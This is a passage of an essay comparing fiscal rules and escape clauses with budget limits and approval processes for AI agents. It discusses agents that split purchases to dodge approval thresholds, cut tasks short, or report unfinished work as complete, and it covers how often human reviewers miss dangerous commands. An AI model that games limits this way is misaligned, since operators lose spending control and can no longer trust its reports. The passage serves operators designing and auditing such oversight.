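Developers have seen similar behavior in commercial models. In September 2025 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried as it approached the end of its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. It took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, and because it underestimated the remaining space, it sometimes did this with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety" and reduced it by giving the model a much larger window than it would be allowed to fill. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the problem had largely disappeared with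 Claude Opus 4.5. Both reports come from companies building products rather than from controlled experiments, so they don't establish how common the behavior was or whether other models share it.

Cognition's remedy suggests that the limit an agent sees can matter as much as the one the operator enforces. An operator could show the agent a generous budget and enforce a lower one, but then the agent can't plan for the real limit and may stop halfway through a task. The operator would deal with the miscalculation more directly by telling the agent exactly how much remains and reserving enough for an orderly finish.

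### Splitting purchases to stay under a threshold

People can get around a limit on the number of units by packing more into each one, and around a limit on the size of each unit by dividing a large unit into smaller ones. Officials can avoid a competitive tender, for example, by splitting one large contract into several small ones, or by setting a contract's estimated value just below the threshold for a tender.

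Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that after a Czech reform let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values, contracts piled up just under those values. The pile-up alone doesn't show whether officials split larger contracts, and some may simply have trimmed a project to fit. A further sign of splitting would be several related contracts that together exceed the threshold.

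Officials' behavior only suggests that agents will split purchases, but agents have the same opportunity to do so. An agent whose payment card has limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month can buy $240 of supplies in three orders of $80. Every order passes, and the monthly total is no higher than with one order. Splitting therefore avoids the review of large purchases but not the limit on total spending. To close this gap, the operator can apply the $100 limit to the total of all orders to the same supplier over, say, seven days. An agent may then spread an order over several suppliers, so it also helps to group purchases by task.

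### Telling adaptation from gaming in the logs

An agent adapts to a limit when it uses less of what the operator wanted to limit, and games the limit when it keeps the count low without reducing that use. The signs in the table follow from the cases above, and nobody has yet tested how reliably they work for agents.

| Pattern in the logs | Suggests ordinary adaptation | Suggests gaming |
|---|---|---|
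| More calls in each step | Total calls and cost per finished task stay level or fall | The operator meant to limit calls, and the total rises |
| Little spending just before a reset | Spending after the reset is normal | Spending jumps just after the reset by about the same amount |
| Many purchases just under a limit | The items are unrelated, or come at a standard price | Orders for one need, close together, add up to more than the limit |
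| A task that ends early | The result passes its tests | The agent skipped checks or reported unfinished work as complete |

Agents' spending should cluster more tightly just below a limit than governments' deficits do. A finance minister can't control tax revenue or the cost of unemployment, so a government that aims for a 2.9% deficit may end up with 2% or 4%. An agent usually sees the price before it buys, so a cluster of orders between $95 and $100 would be more suspicious than a cluster of deficits between 2.5% and 3%.

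None of this proves that the gaming is deliberate. An agent might split an order because the supplier's website offers small packs, or because an earlier large order failed and it learned only that small ones go through. Showing intent requires evidence of what the agent knew. If its instructions said that purchases above $100 need approval, and it mentioned avoiding that approval in its written reasoning, that is strong evidence of intent. If it didn't mention this, that proves little, because an agent's written reasoning can leave out what drove its choice. The operator should close the loophole whether or not the agent meant to exploit it. Intent matters more for deciding whether to trust the agent with other limits that are harder to check.

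If the logs don't show why purchases cluster just below the $100 approval limit, the operator can raise the limit to $150 for a random half of similar tasks. If the cluster in that half moves to just below $150, the limit is causing it. If it stays just below $100, ordinary prices probably explain it. The operator would then compare the total cost per task in the two halves and look for related orders, to see whether the agent bought less or only divided its purchases differently.

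## Limits that tighten when the need is greatest

A fixed limit doesn't adjust to need, so it leaves a government the least room when it most needs to spend. Economists call a policy procyclical if it tightens in bad times and loosens in good ones.

### How a recession turns a deficit limit into a spending cut

Suppose a country has a GDP of 1,000 billion, and its government collects 40% of that in tax and spends 420 billion. The deficit is 20 billion, or 2% of GDP, which is below a limit of 3%. A recession then shrinks GDP by 4%, to 960 billion. Revenue falls to 384 billion, and unemployment benefits push spending up to 426 billion. The deficit is now 42 billion, or 4.4% of GDP, although the government has not changed any policy. The limit allows only 28.8 billion, so the government has to cut spending or raise taxes by a total of 13.2 billion.

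Spending cuts reduce the incomes of public employees and suppliers, who then pay less tax. If each billion of cuts lowers GDP by a billion, the government has to cut about 23 billion instead of 13 billion to get back under the limit.

If GDP instead rises by 4%, revenue grows to 416 billion and lower benefits reduce spending to 414 billion. The government has a surplus of 2 billion, while the limit permits a deficit of 31 billion. It could therefore spend another 33 billion, and would then enter the next recession with that spending in place. The limit permits this extra spending without requiring it, but does require cuts in a recession.

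### Strict and weak rules in US states

Nearly every US state has a balanced-budget rule. Some rules only require the governor to propose a balanced budget, while the strictest forbid the state from carrying a deficit into the next fiscal year. Economists can therefore compare how states under different rules respond to similar bad news.

Poterba (1994), in *State Responses to Fiscal Crises*, measured unexpected deficits in 27 states with annual budgets between 1988 and 1992. The study compared each state's budget forecast with the outcome, after removing the effect of spending cuts and tax rises made during the year. Without that correction, a state that had quickly closed its gap would seem never to have had one.

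For every $100 of unexpected deficit, states with strict rules cut spending by $44 within the year, compared with $17 in states with weak rules. Only four of the 27 states had weak rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. States that expected to end the year with a balance below 2% of spending cut $55 per $100, while the others cut $25. An unexpected surplus of $100 raised spending by only $3, so there was little sign, at least within the same year, of the extra spending that a deficit limit permits in good times.

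Clemens and Miran (2010), in *The effects of state budget cuts on employment and income*, compare two states that each had a surprise deficit of about $150 per person in 1991. Mississippi, which has a law against ending the year in deficit, cut $46 per person during the year. Michigan, which could carry the deficit into the next year's budget, cut $15. States of both kinds eventually pay off their deficits, so a strict rule mainly moves the cuts forward into the worst year. Rueben, Randall and Boddupalli (2018), reviewing research on state budgets, also report that states with stricter rules adjust their spending faster in recessions.

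The harm these cuts do is harder to measure. In their 2010 draft, Clemens and Miran estimated that each dollar of cuts lowered state income by $1.70, with a margin of error from about zero to $3.50. In *The role of fiscal institutions in analysis of fiscal policy* (2011), they wrote that problems with their method prevented a clean estimate. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports their preferred figure as about 40 cents. The published article, *Fiscal Policy Multipliers on Subnational Government Spending* (2012), still concludes that balanced-budget rules make state spending substantially procyclical and that stricter rules speed up the adjustment.

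Strict rules may also steady the economy. Fatás and Mihov studied 48 states from 1963 to 2000 in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Fiscal Rules in the U.S. States* (2003 working paper, published as an article in 2006). They point out that a strict rule limits a state's ability to cushion a downturn, but also limits erratic spending that politicians choose for their own reasons, which can itself disturb the economy. They found evidence of both effects and concluded that the steadier spending reduced swings in output.

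Other studies of the states disagree about the net effect. *Restraining Yourself* (Bayoumi and Eichengreen) found that the strictest restraints reduced the cushioning from state budgets by around 40% in the 1970s and 1980s. But *The Costs and Benefits of Fiscal Rules* (Alesina and Bayoumi) found no effect on how much state output varied, and *Does it Cost to be Virtuous?* (Canova and Pappa, 2004) found similar business cycles in states with tight and loose limits. The evidence that strict rules speed up cuts is much better than the evidence that they deepen recessions. The federal government can keep spending when a state can't, so these results may understate the risk for a country.

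### Procyclical budgets in Europe

*Do EU Fiscal Rules Support or Hinder Counter-Cyclical Fiscal Policy?* (Larch, Orseau and van der Wielen, 2020) covers close to 40 countries inside and outside the EU. It measures each government's budget excluding interest payments and the automatic effects of the economic cycle. It counts a year as procyclical if the government tightened its budget by more than 0.25% of GDP when the economy was below its normal capacity, or loosened it by more than that when the economy was above.

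By this measure, 59% of yearly budgets in the EU were procyclical, compared with 56% elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. EU rules are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of procyclical budgets. But governments tended to support the economy in very large crises, such as in 2009 and 2020.

When EU governments kept to the spending limit, the odds of a procyclical budget were about half as high. Halving the odds would lower a 59% chance to 42%. The result was similar for the debt rule and the limit on the deficit adjusted for the cycle. For the plain 3% deficit limit, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. That fits the arithmetic above, because a boom makes a deficit limit easy to meet. Larch and colleagues recall the Irish finance minister Charles McCreevy's remark from the early 2000s, "When I have it, I spend it". Several countries met the deficit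 and debt limits before the 2008 crisis and then had no room to respond to it.

They also applied the spending and cyclically adjusted rules to years before the EU had adopted them. Their result therefore describes governments that behaved as the rules require, and such governments may have been more prudent anyway. Paetz, an economist at Germany's Macroeconomic Policy Institute, is less favorable to the rules and finds that they improve policy somewhat in upturns but make it more destabilising in downturns. Expenditure rules did better than deficit or debt rules.

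More flexible rules seem to reduce the problem. Larch and colleagues cite 2008 work by Debrun and others that linked deficit and debt rules to more procyclical policy, unless the rules adjusted for the economic cycle or applied over several years.

### Adjusting the deficit for the cycle

A structural balance rule limits the deficit that would remain if the economy were running at its normal capacity, or potential output. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential. Officials calculate

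structural balance = actual balance − *a* × output gap,

where *a* is the effect of a one-point gap on the budget. Suppose *a* is 0.5, the deficit is 4.5% of GDP and output is 4% below potential. The recession then accounts for two points of the deficit, and the structural deficit is 2.5%. A government with a structural limit of 2.5% would not have to cut anything.

The weakness is that nobody can observe potential output. Economists estimate it from past data, and new data can change their estimates for years. If they later decide that output was only 2% below potential, the structural deficit in the example becomes 3.5%, and a government that seemed to comply was one percentage point over its limit. Larch and colleagues call these revisions significant and cite Zsolt Darvas, who finds them large enough to defeat deliberate attempts to steady the economy under EU rules.

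Errors are especially troublesome in a boom. If output is 3% above potential but officials think the economy has become permanently richer, they will estimate the gap at zero and understate the structural deficit by 1.5 points. The rule then lets the government spend revenue that will disappear when the boom ends.

Better estimates would probably not solve the whole problem. Larch and colleagues also measured the cycle by unemployment and industrial production, which officials know soon and revise less. Governments still tended to tighten fiscal policy when these indicators worsened, so politics and worries about debt seem to matter more than poor measurement.

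### Limiting spending instead

A government controls most of its spending but can't control how much tax revenue it loses in a recession. An expenditure rule therefore caps spending and lets the deficit move with revenue. The cap stays in place during a boom, so the extra revenue reduces borrowing.

Switzerland's debt brake gets a similar result with a formula:

spending ceiling = expected receipts × (trend GDP / expected GDP).

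Suppose federal receipts are normally 80 billion francs and move in proportion to GDP.

| GDP compared with trend | Receipts (billion francs) | Adjustment factor | Spending ceiling (billion francs) | Budget balance at the ceiling (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% below | 76.8 | 1.042 | 80 | −3.2 |
| On trend | 80.0 | 1.000 | 80 | 0 |
| 4% above | 83.2 | 0.962 | 80 | +3.2 |

The ceiling stays at 80 billion francs throughout, while the budget moves from deficit to surplus. But officials have to estimate the trend, and if their estimate is 1% too high, the ceiling is 0.8 billion francs too high.

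The EU's net spending paths, which began in 2025 according to Alonso and colleagues, also let the deficit move with revenue. They exclude interest and the part of unemployment benefits that varies with the economy, and they count new tax cuts as spending. If a country's path allows net spending to grow from 500 billion to 515 billion and the government cuts taxes by 5 billion, it can spend only 510 billion. If instead a recession reduces tax revenue by 20 billion, the government can still spend 515 billion. Officials use estimates of potential output when they first set the path, but a new estimate does not automatically change the limit each year.

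An expenditure rule can fail to contain debt when a loss of revenue is permanent. If annual revenue falls by 20 billion and never recovers, the government borrows 20 billion more every year while staying within its spending limit. Officials therefore need to check the limit against the debt anchor every few years.

### Hard tasks and costly runs

For an agent, the counterpart of a recession is a hard task or a surge of work. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much token use varies between tasks. They ran eight models four times each on every one of 500 real software problems. The problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more on average than the one that used the fewest.

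Even on the same problem, a model's longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its shortest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many as others. Token use also varied more from run to run on problems that took more tokens. All eight models are older than the current leading ones, so the amounts may have changed.

A fixed token limit therefore tends to stop agents on hard tasks, much as a deficit limit forces cuts in a recession. But heavy token use doesn't always mean that an agent needs the tokens. When Bai and colleagues compared runs of the same problem, the success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. Agents in the expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Models also used more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved, with a difference of less than 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5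 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A limit that stops an agent on a hard task may therefore interrupt useful work, or it may end an attempt that would have failed anyway.

This suggests a counterpart to the expenditure rule. An agent can't control the length of a project's files, but it can control how often it edits the same file. An operator could therefore set a tight cap on repeated edits and failed retries, and a looser one on total tokens. Bai and colleagues did not test such a cap, and some hard problems may need many edits.

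### Fixed, scaled and pooled limits

Suppose an operator has 20 million tokens for ten tasks. Eight are easy and need 1 million each, and two are hard and need 6 million each, for a total of exactly 20 million. The table shows how many tasks the agents finish under four kinds of limit. In the last column, the agent gets stuck on the first task, an easy one, and keeps using tokens until something stops it.

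| Limit | Finished if all goes well | Finished if the first task gets stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 2 million per task | 8 | 7 |
| Scaled: 1 million for easy tasks, 6 million for hard ones | 10 | 9 |
| Pooled: 20 million for all ten, with no limit per task | 10 | 0 |
| Pooled, with a ceiling of 6 million per task | 10 | 4 to 8, depending on the order |

Under the fixed limit, the agents fail both hard tasks and waste the 4 million tokens they use on them. The scaled limit does best in the table because the operator knows in advance which tasks are hard. If the operator mistakes one hard task for an easy one, that task gets 1 million tokens and fails.

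Pooling doesn't require a difficulty estimate for each task. It also needs less slack, because tasks that use fewer tokens than average partly offset those that use more. Suppose 100 tasks use 2 million tokens each on average, with a standard deviation of 2 million. An operator who budgets each task separately at two standard deviations above the average has to set aside 600 million tokens. If the tasks' token use is independent, the standard deviation of the total is only 20 million (2 million × √100), so a pool of 240 million gives the same two-standard-deviation margin.

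The drawback of pooling is that one user can take what others save. Lamb and colleagues describe a similar problem in training. If one constraint covers all budget sizes, an agent can overspend on tight budgets and offset this by underspending on generous ones. They avoided this by tracking overspending separately at each budget size. An operator can likewise pool tokens within a team but keep a separate limit for each team.

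No published experiment seems to compare pooled and separate limits for agents. For many similar tasks, a pool with a generous ceiling per task looks like the best starting point, because it works even when difficulty estimates are poor and still limits a runaway task. A scaled limit makes more sense for a few large tasks, where overruns on some are less likely to be offset by savings on others.

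### Who estimates the difficulty

Whoever supplies the estimate affects the limit, just as the officials who estimate the output gap affect how much a government may borrow. Human experts do not predict token use well. Bai and colleagues used problems for which experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need. The rank correlation between these estimates and token use was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

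Agents did little better when they inspected the code and forecast their own use. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. All the models tended to underestimate their use. If past forecasts were half of actual use, an operator could double every new forecast, but that would not help to tell hard tasks from easy ones. Forecasting used less than 6% as many tokens as the task itself for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as many for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

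The person who requests the work can also affect how many tokens it takes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that agents used 29.7% more tokens when researchers reduced full task specifications to plain descriptions of the problem. If a vague request increases token use and the operator responds with a larger allowance, the requester has no reason to make the request clearer. Requesters may also exaggerate a task's difficulty to get a bigger budget, just as a government might prefer a gloomy estimate of the output gap because it permits a larger deficit.

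Records of similar past tasks are harder to manipulate, but they show only how many tokens agents used, not how many the tasks required. A task that took 6 million tokens may have needed only 3 million. The required amount is somewhat like potential output, which nobody can observe even afterwards. An operator can rely less on estimates by starting with a standard allowance and adding more when the agent passes a test or solves part of the problem. This favors tasks with visible intermediate progress, so a person may need to review the others.

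### When many agents run short together

Cutting public spending can deepen the recession that led to the cuts, but blocking one agent doesn't make its task harder. We can therefore learn little about a single agent from the American and European evidence on economic damage. The closest parallel among agents is an emergency in which many of them reach their limits at once.

Suppose a company has 50 customer-support agents that each need 500,000 tokens on a normal day and are limited to 1 million. If a service failure raises each agent's need to 1.5 million, all 50 will stop with a third of the day's work undone, leaving the company 25 million tokens short. Pooling their limits wouldn't help here, because no agent has tokens to spare. Pooling helps when agents' needs vary independently, but an emergency raises them all at once.

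A reserve helps. US states keep "rainy-day funds" for this purpose, and Fatás and Mihov cite evidence that the funds smooth spending best when deposits are automatic and officials have little discretion over withdrawals. If the company set aside 10% of the unused allowance, it would save 2.5 million tokens each normal day, enough to cover one such emergency after ten days.

Limits could also make an emergency worse if agents share a budget. Suppose a database fails and hundreds of agents keep retrying their requests to it. Their retries use up the shared budget, and the limit stops the agent that is repairing the database. The failure lasts longer, and the other agents have more work to catch up on. The operator can prevent this by capping retries and giving the repair agent a budget that no other agent can use.

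## Exceptions: when a limit may be exceeded and who decides

An escape clause lets a government temporarily exceed a fiscal limit under stated conditions. Many early fiscal rules had none, which left governments little room to respond to severe shocks such as the financial crisis of the late 2000s. Alonso and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of fiscal rules had an escape clause by the end of 2024, over twice the share in 2000.

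### What a clause has to settle

The drafters of an escape clause have to decide which events justify an exception, who may declare it, how far and for how long the government may exceed the limit, and how it must return to the limit afterward.

Exception clauses usually cover wars, natural disasters and severe recessions. Some add a numerical trigger, such as a fall in growth of a given size. Drafters generally pick triggers that the government can't directly control, so that it can't invoke the clause whenever it likes. The procedure for declaring an exception varies by country. Azerbaijan's clause requires only a presidential decree that gives reasons. In Kenya and Mongolia, parliament must approve, and in Ireland and Panama, the fiscal council, an independent budget watchdog, gives an opinion.

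Clauses tend to be vaguer about how an exception ends. Among those that state a duration, the average rose from 1 year in 2000 to 1.7 years in 2024. Many don't require the government to publish a plan for returning to the limit. Honduras requires its government to cut the deficit by at least 0.5 percentage points of GDP a year until it reaches 1%, but sets no deadline. Starting from a deficit of 4%, that could take six years.

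Governments rarely used the escape clauses in their fiscal rules before the pandemic. From 2010 to 2019, an average of fewer than two countries a year had one active. About 50 countries used one or suspended their rules in 2020, and 38 still had a clause active in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Much of the drop in 2024 probably came from the EU, whose clause covered all 27 members until the end of 2023.

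Some exceptions outlasted their original reason. The EU activated its escape clause for the pandemic and extended it because of the war in Ukraine. Iceland activated one after an airline went bankrupt and extended it through 2025 because of the pandemic. The IMF concluded that escape clauses gave governments the flexibility they needed in 2020, but that extending them beyond the first shock made the rules less credible.

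### The EU's defence clause

EU law also lets a single country depart from its agreed spending path in "exceptional circumstances outside the control of the Member State". After Russia's invasion of Ukraine and growing doubts about American protection, the European Commission proposed that governments use this national clause together to pay for defence. Euronews (2025) reported that they used it for the first time in 2025.

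From 2025 to 2028, a government with the clause may exceed its path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year to cover any increase in defence spending since a reference year, usually 2021. If a country spent 1.3% of GDP on defence in 2021 and spends 2.3% in 2026, the clause covers the whole increase of one percentage point. If it spends 3.3%, the clause covers only 1.5 points of the two-point increase. A government that borrowed the maximum in all four years would add about 6% of GDP to its debt.

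In June 2026 the Commission offered to widen the clause to energy, after war in the Middle East had raised prices. Under the terms in the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), governments can use part of the 1.5% for measures that reduce dependence on imported fossil fuels, up to 0.3% of GDP a year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028. The exception therefore has both a per-period limit and an aggregate cap, so a government can use the full yearly amount in only two of the three years. Countries that had already used their full 1.5% on defence could still receive limited extra room.

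Italy shows how far the defence clause moved from its original purpose. In May, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni asked for room to shield households and businesses from energy prices, but Italy would have to activate the clause to get it, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to grant greater fiscal flexibility to certain EU countries*. Italy applied in September, the 19th country to do so, and the Commission backed the request in October, according to Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026). The Council of the EU approved it on 9 November (Bonini, 2026, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*).

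The Commission must first find that an exception won't endanger a country's finances over the medium term, and then the Council decides. This procedure is stricter than those in most national clauses. But when Italy's request arrived, 18 of the 27 governments on the Council already had the same exception, so their ministers were badly placed to refuse it. Spain had become the 18th in June, according to Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*.

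The exception can also apply after its end date. The clause will still cover later payments on contracts signed by 2028, as the economist Heimberger (2026) explains in *Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*. For example, a government could order tanks in 2028 and use the exception when it pays for them in 2031.

Governments don't have to pay back what they spend under the clause. The Commission only tells them to use the years to 2028 to fit higher defence spending into their budgets. Heimberger argues that the clause therefore postpones the adjustment, and that governments will later have to raise taxes or cut other spending. The EU's independent fiscal advisers wanted governments that use the clause to draw up "sound medium-term strategies" for financing defence (Agence Europe, *European Fiscal Board recommends fiscal restraint for euro area*).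 Few people expect Europe's defence spending to fall back in 2029, so a temporary exception doesn't suit it well.

The size limit has had some force. In its June assessment, the European Commission found that Bulgaria, Croatia, Lithuania and Slovenia had overspent in 2025 even after allowing for the exception. The clause also leaves the 3% deficit limit in place. In November 2026 the Commission examined whether Germany and Lithuania, which both have the clause, were meeting that limit, according to EUbusiness's *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026).

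### Emergencies and wars outside US spending caps

For ten years, the US Budget Control Act of 2011 capped the spending that Congress approves each year. If Congress and the president both designated money as an emergency requirement or as funding for overseas military operations, the cap rose by the same amount. With a cap of $550 billion and $70 billion of designated war funding, Congress could spend $620 billion and still comply.

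The law defined an emergency as sudden, urgent, unforeseen and temporary, but let Congress and the president decide whether a case qualified. It did not limit the amount of spending they could designate as an emergency or require that the money be repaid. Under an earlier set of caps, Congress had designated about $4.5 billion for the 2000 census as emergency spending, even though the Constitution requires a census every ten years.

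War funding offered an even easier way around the caps. The Trump administration's budget request for 2020 included about $164 billion in war funding for the Defense Department. About $98 billion of that was for the department's ordinary costs, so the regular defence budget would have stayed at the cap on paper. Congress raised the caps instead.

Requiring two approvals gives little protection when both approvers want the money. The requirement might have worked better if one of them had been responsible for the total, or if the law had limited how much they could designate in a year.

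### Colombia's suspension in 2025

In June 2025 Colombia's government suspended its fiscal rule for three years, although Alonso and colleagues record a two-year horizon for the country's escape clause. The government cited weak tax revenue and spending it could not easily cut, and raised its deficit forecast for the year to about 7% of GDP.

A council of senior economic officials led by the finance minister made the decision. The law required the council to consult an independent committee that monitors the rule, but not to follow its advice. The committee advised against suspending the rule, but the council did so anyway.

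The rating agencies Moody's and S&P downgraded Colombia's debt the same month. The downgrades don't show the effect of the suspension, because the deficit was already growing and might have led to them anyway. Still, Colombia's clause is a clear example of one whose trigger nobody outside the government could enforce. Weak revenue can result from a sudden shock or from overly optimistic forecasts, and a government that can treat bad forecasts as an emergency has little reason to forecast carefully.

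### When checking a request is worth the cost

Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) modelled the choice between a firm limit and an exception. They studied someone who knows they will be tempted to consume too much but can't predict what they will need, and nobody can check the need afterwards. Under fairly general conditions, the best rule is a simple cap with complete freedom below it.

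Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add the possibility of checking. An overseer sets limits for a spender who knows the true need and wants to spend more than the overseer thinks right. The overseer can't use payments or fines, but it can commit to a rule in advance and can learn the true need with certainty at a fixed cost. If that cost is low enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The spender can choose any amount up to the threshold, and can exceed it by requesting a check and receiving exactly what the check shows it needs.

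An example without checks uses values from the 2016 version of *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, converted to dollars. Tasks need between $50 and $150, with every amount equally likely, and the spender always wants $12 more than the task needs. The harm from overspending or underspending grows with the square of the error. The best cap is $138. Tasks that need up to $126 get $12 more than they need. All tasks that need more than $126 get $138, which is the average need in that group, so their overspending and underspending cancel out.

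The case with checks is simplest when the spender always spends as much as it is allowed. Halac and Yared prove that, for such a spender, a threshold with an exception is the best rule whenever any checking is worthwhile. The table shows the best rule at different prices for a check, assuming that an error of *x* dollars costs the overseer *x*²/100 dollars (so a $10 error costs $1 and a $30 error costs $9).

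| Cost of one check | Limit without a check | Exceptions for needs above | Tasks checked | Average cost of errors and checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $60 | $70 | 80% | $0.87 |
| $4 | $70 | $90 | 60% | $2.93 |
| $9 | $80 | $110 | 40% | $5.40 |
| $25 or more | $100 | No exceptions | 0% | $8.33 |

In the $9 row, a task that needs $110 would be $30 short under the $80 limit. That shortfall would cost $9, the same as a check, so exceptions begin at $110. Tasks that need between $80 and $110 get only $80 because checking them would cost more than it saved.

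When checks are cheaper, the overseer sets a tighter limit, because it can rely on exceptions for larger needs. Even at $1 a check, a fifth of tasks go unchecked, and Halac and Yared prove that checking every request is never best.

When the spender's bias is milder and checking is more burdensome, the overseer may do better by checking only medium-sized requests and letting large ones through. This means allowing overspending that it would later want to forbid. An overseer that can't commit to doing so should use a threshold with an exception whenever checking is worthwhile. Most operators of AI agents are in this position because they can change a limit at any time. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) derives a similar arrangement for import tariffs, which governments may set freely below a negotiated cap but may raise above it only after verification.

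All of this depends on a check that reveals how large the spender's need is. In the model, a spender with a small need doesn't ask for an exception because the check would show that the need is small. If reviewers approve nearly everything, that spender has no reason not to ask.

### How carefully people review agents' requests

Many agents have to ask a person before they take certain actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who are asked too often stop paying close attention to what they approve.

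The best figures on how people review an agent's requests come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after a tester had seen 50 or more requests.

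The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The test also concerned dangerous commands, not requests for money. A reviewer might examine a request for $500 more carefully, or might find it even harder to judge.

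If reviewers caught unjustified budget requests at the same rate, requiring approval for exceptions would provide very little control. An agent that asked for money it didn't need would get it 86% of the time. If it asked again after a refusal and the second decision were independent of the first, its overall chance of getting the money would be 98%.

People also grant standing exceptions to avoid permission requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off these requests or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. These users made the exception normal, as governments did when they kept their escape clauses open after 2020.

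### Wallets that refill themselves

With an automatic refill, nobody reviews the request. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, retells a *Fortune* report about Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing software company Maxio. Jenkins had given an agent a token-buying wallet that charged a card another $1,000 whenever its balance reached zero. The agent spent about $1,000 over a weekend, and Jenkins found out at dinner. He thought the agent's efficiency was worth the occasional surprise.

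The total spent was small, but the setting fixed only the size of each refill, not how many there could be. At $1,000 every two days, the agent would spend $15,000 in a month. As an escape clause, the refill has a very weak trigger, because the agent activates it by using up its money. No one reviews the refills, and they have no end date and require no repayment.

Refills can prevent a spending limit from interrupting good work, and the operator can still cap total spending by limiting the number of refills. An agent with a $1,000 wallet and at most two refills a month can spend no more than $3,000 in that month. A message to the operator at each refill would give some warning before the money ran out.

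### Making approval more than a habit

Four changes could make approvals more useful when reviewers grant them by habit, though most of the evidence for these changes comes from governments or from requests to run commands.

The operator could improve review by having the agent make fewer, larger requests, but that would not be enough by itself. An agent that now asks 60 times a day for $5 could ask once for $300, with a list of what it intends to buy. The reviewer would be fresher and would see the whole purpose. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have spotted a danger. Even the fresh testers in Anthropic's study missed about five in six dangerous commands, and with larger requests each mistaken approval covers more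 money.

An outside trigger is a stronger check because it depends on a fact the agent can't influence, rather than the agent's account of its own need. An operator could raise a $100 limit to $130 when a supplier's published price rises by 30%, or release extra tokens when a monitoring system reports an outage. The agent's claim that it has nearly finished would not count, since agents tend to be too optimistic about that. The triggers need to be narrow. Europe's clause requires circumstances outside a government's control, wording broad enough to have covered spending on both tanks and batteries. A trigger also doesn't establish how much extra spending is justified, so the exception still needs a maximum size.

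Automatic expiry is easier for operators than for governments, because software can restore the old limit after 48 hours without a vote. But expiry doesn't cancel standing commitments, meaning obligations whose costs fall in later periods. An agent with a one-day exception could sign a subscription that costs $200 a month for a year. The operator should count the full $2,400 against the exception on the day the agent signs. Counting commitments this way would also have closed the gap that late payments leave in the EU's clause. If exceptions are too short, the agent will keep asking for renewals, and the reviewer may start approving those by habit too. A different person could review a second renewal.

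The operator can also deduct an exception gradually from later allowances, as with any other overrun. People who have to repay an exception have less reason to exaggerate their need. This works for developers and teams because their work continues. An agent that runs for a single task has no later allowance to lose, and the prospect of losing one may not change its behavior anyway. Repayment also makes no sense when the need has permanently increased. If a developer with $500 a month now needs $800 every month, the administrator should either openly raise the allowance or decide against it.

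An automated reviewer may help with all of these, since Anthropic's blocked commands at the same rate however long the session had lasted. It missed 11% of the dangerous commands, so an agent that can keep trying variations may eventually get one through. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Human reviewers did worse in the study, although a person who is rarely interrupted may look more closely.

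Who should decide depends on what the exception changes. Suppose an agent has a limit of $100 a day and a cap of $2,000 for the whole project. Spending $180 today doesn't change the cap, because the extra $80 comes out of what remains for later days. An automated check or a team leader can reasonably approve it. Raising the cap to $2,500 increases the most the operator can lose, so that request should go to whoever is responsible for the total. The US designations mixed up these two decisions. Each looked like an exception for a particular emergency or war, but it also raised the year's cap, so nobody had to find the money elsewhere.

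## Spending that the limit does not count

A deficit limit holds down debt only if the deficit includes everything the government borrows for, and it often doesn't. For years, debt can rise by more than the recorded deficits, and some governments have stayed within a limit by borrowing in ways that the recorded deficit leaves out.

### How debt outgrows deficits

Suppose a government reports a deficit of 20 billion, but its debt rises by 26 billion. Economists call the extra 6 billion a stock-flow adjustment:

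stock-flow adjustment = change in debt − deficit.

Much of this is harmless. A government that borrows 6 billion and leaves it in the bank owes more but has spent nothing, so its deficit doesn't change. A fall in the currency raises the value of foreign debts. Effects like these should roughly cancel out over the years.

Other adjustments hide spending. If a government borrows 6 billion to cover a state railway's losses, the payment belongs in the deficit, but the government can keep it out by recording it as a purchase of shares in the railway. The accounting rules allow this only when the government expects a market return, and statisticians find that expectation hard to check.

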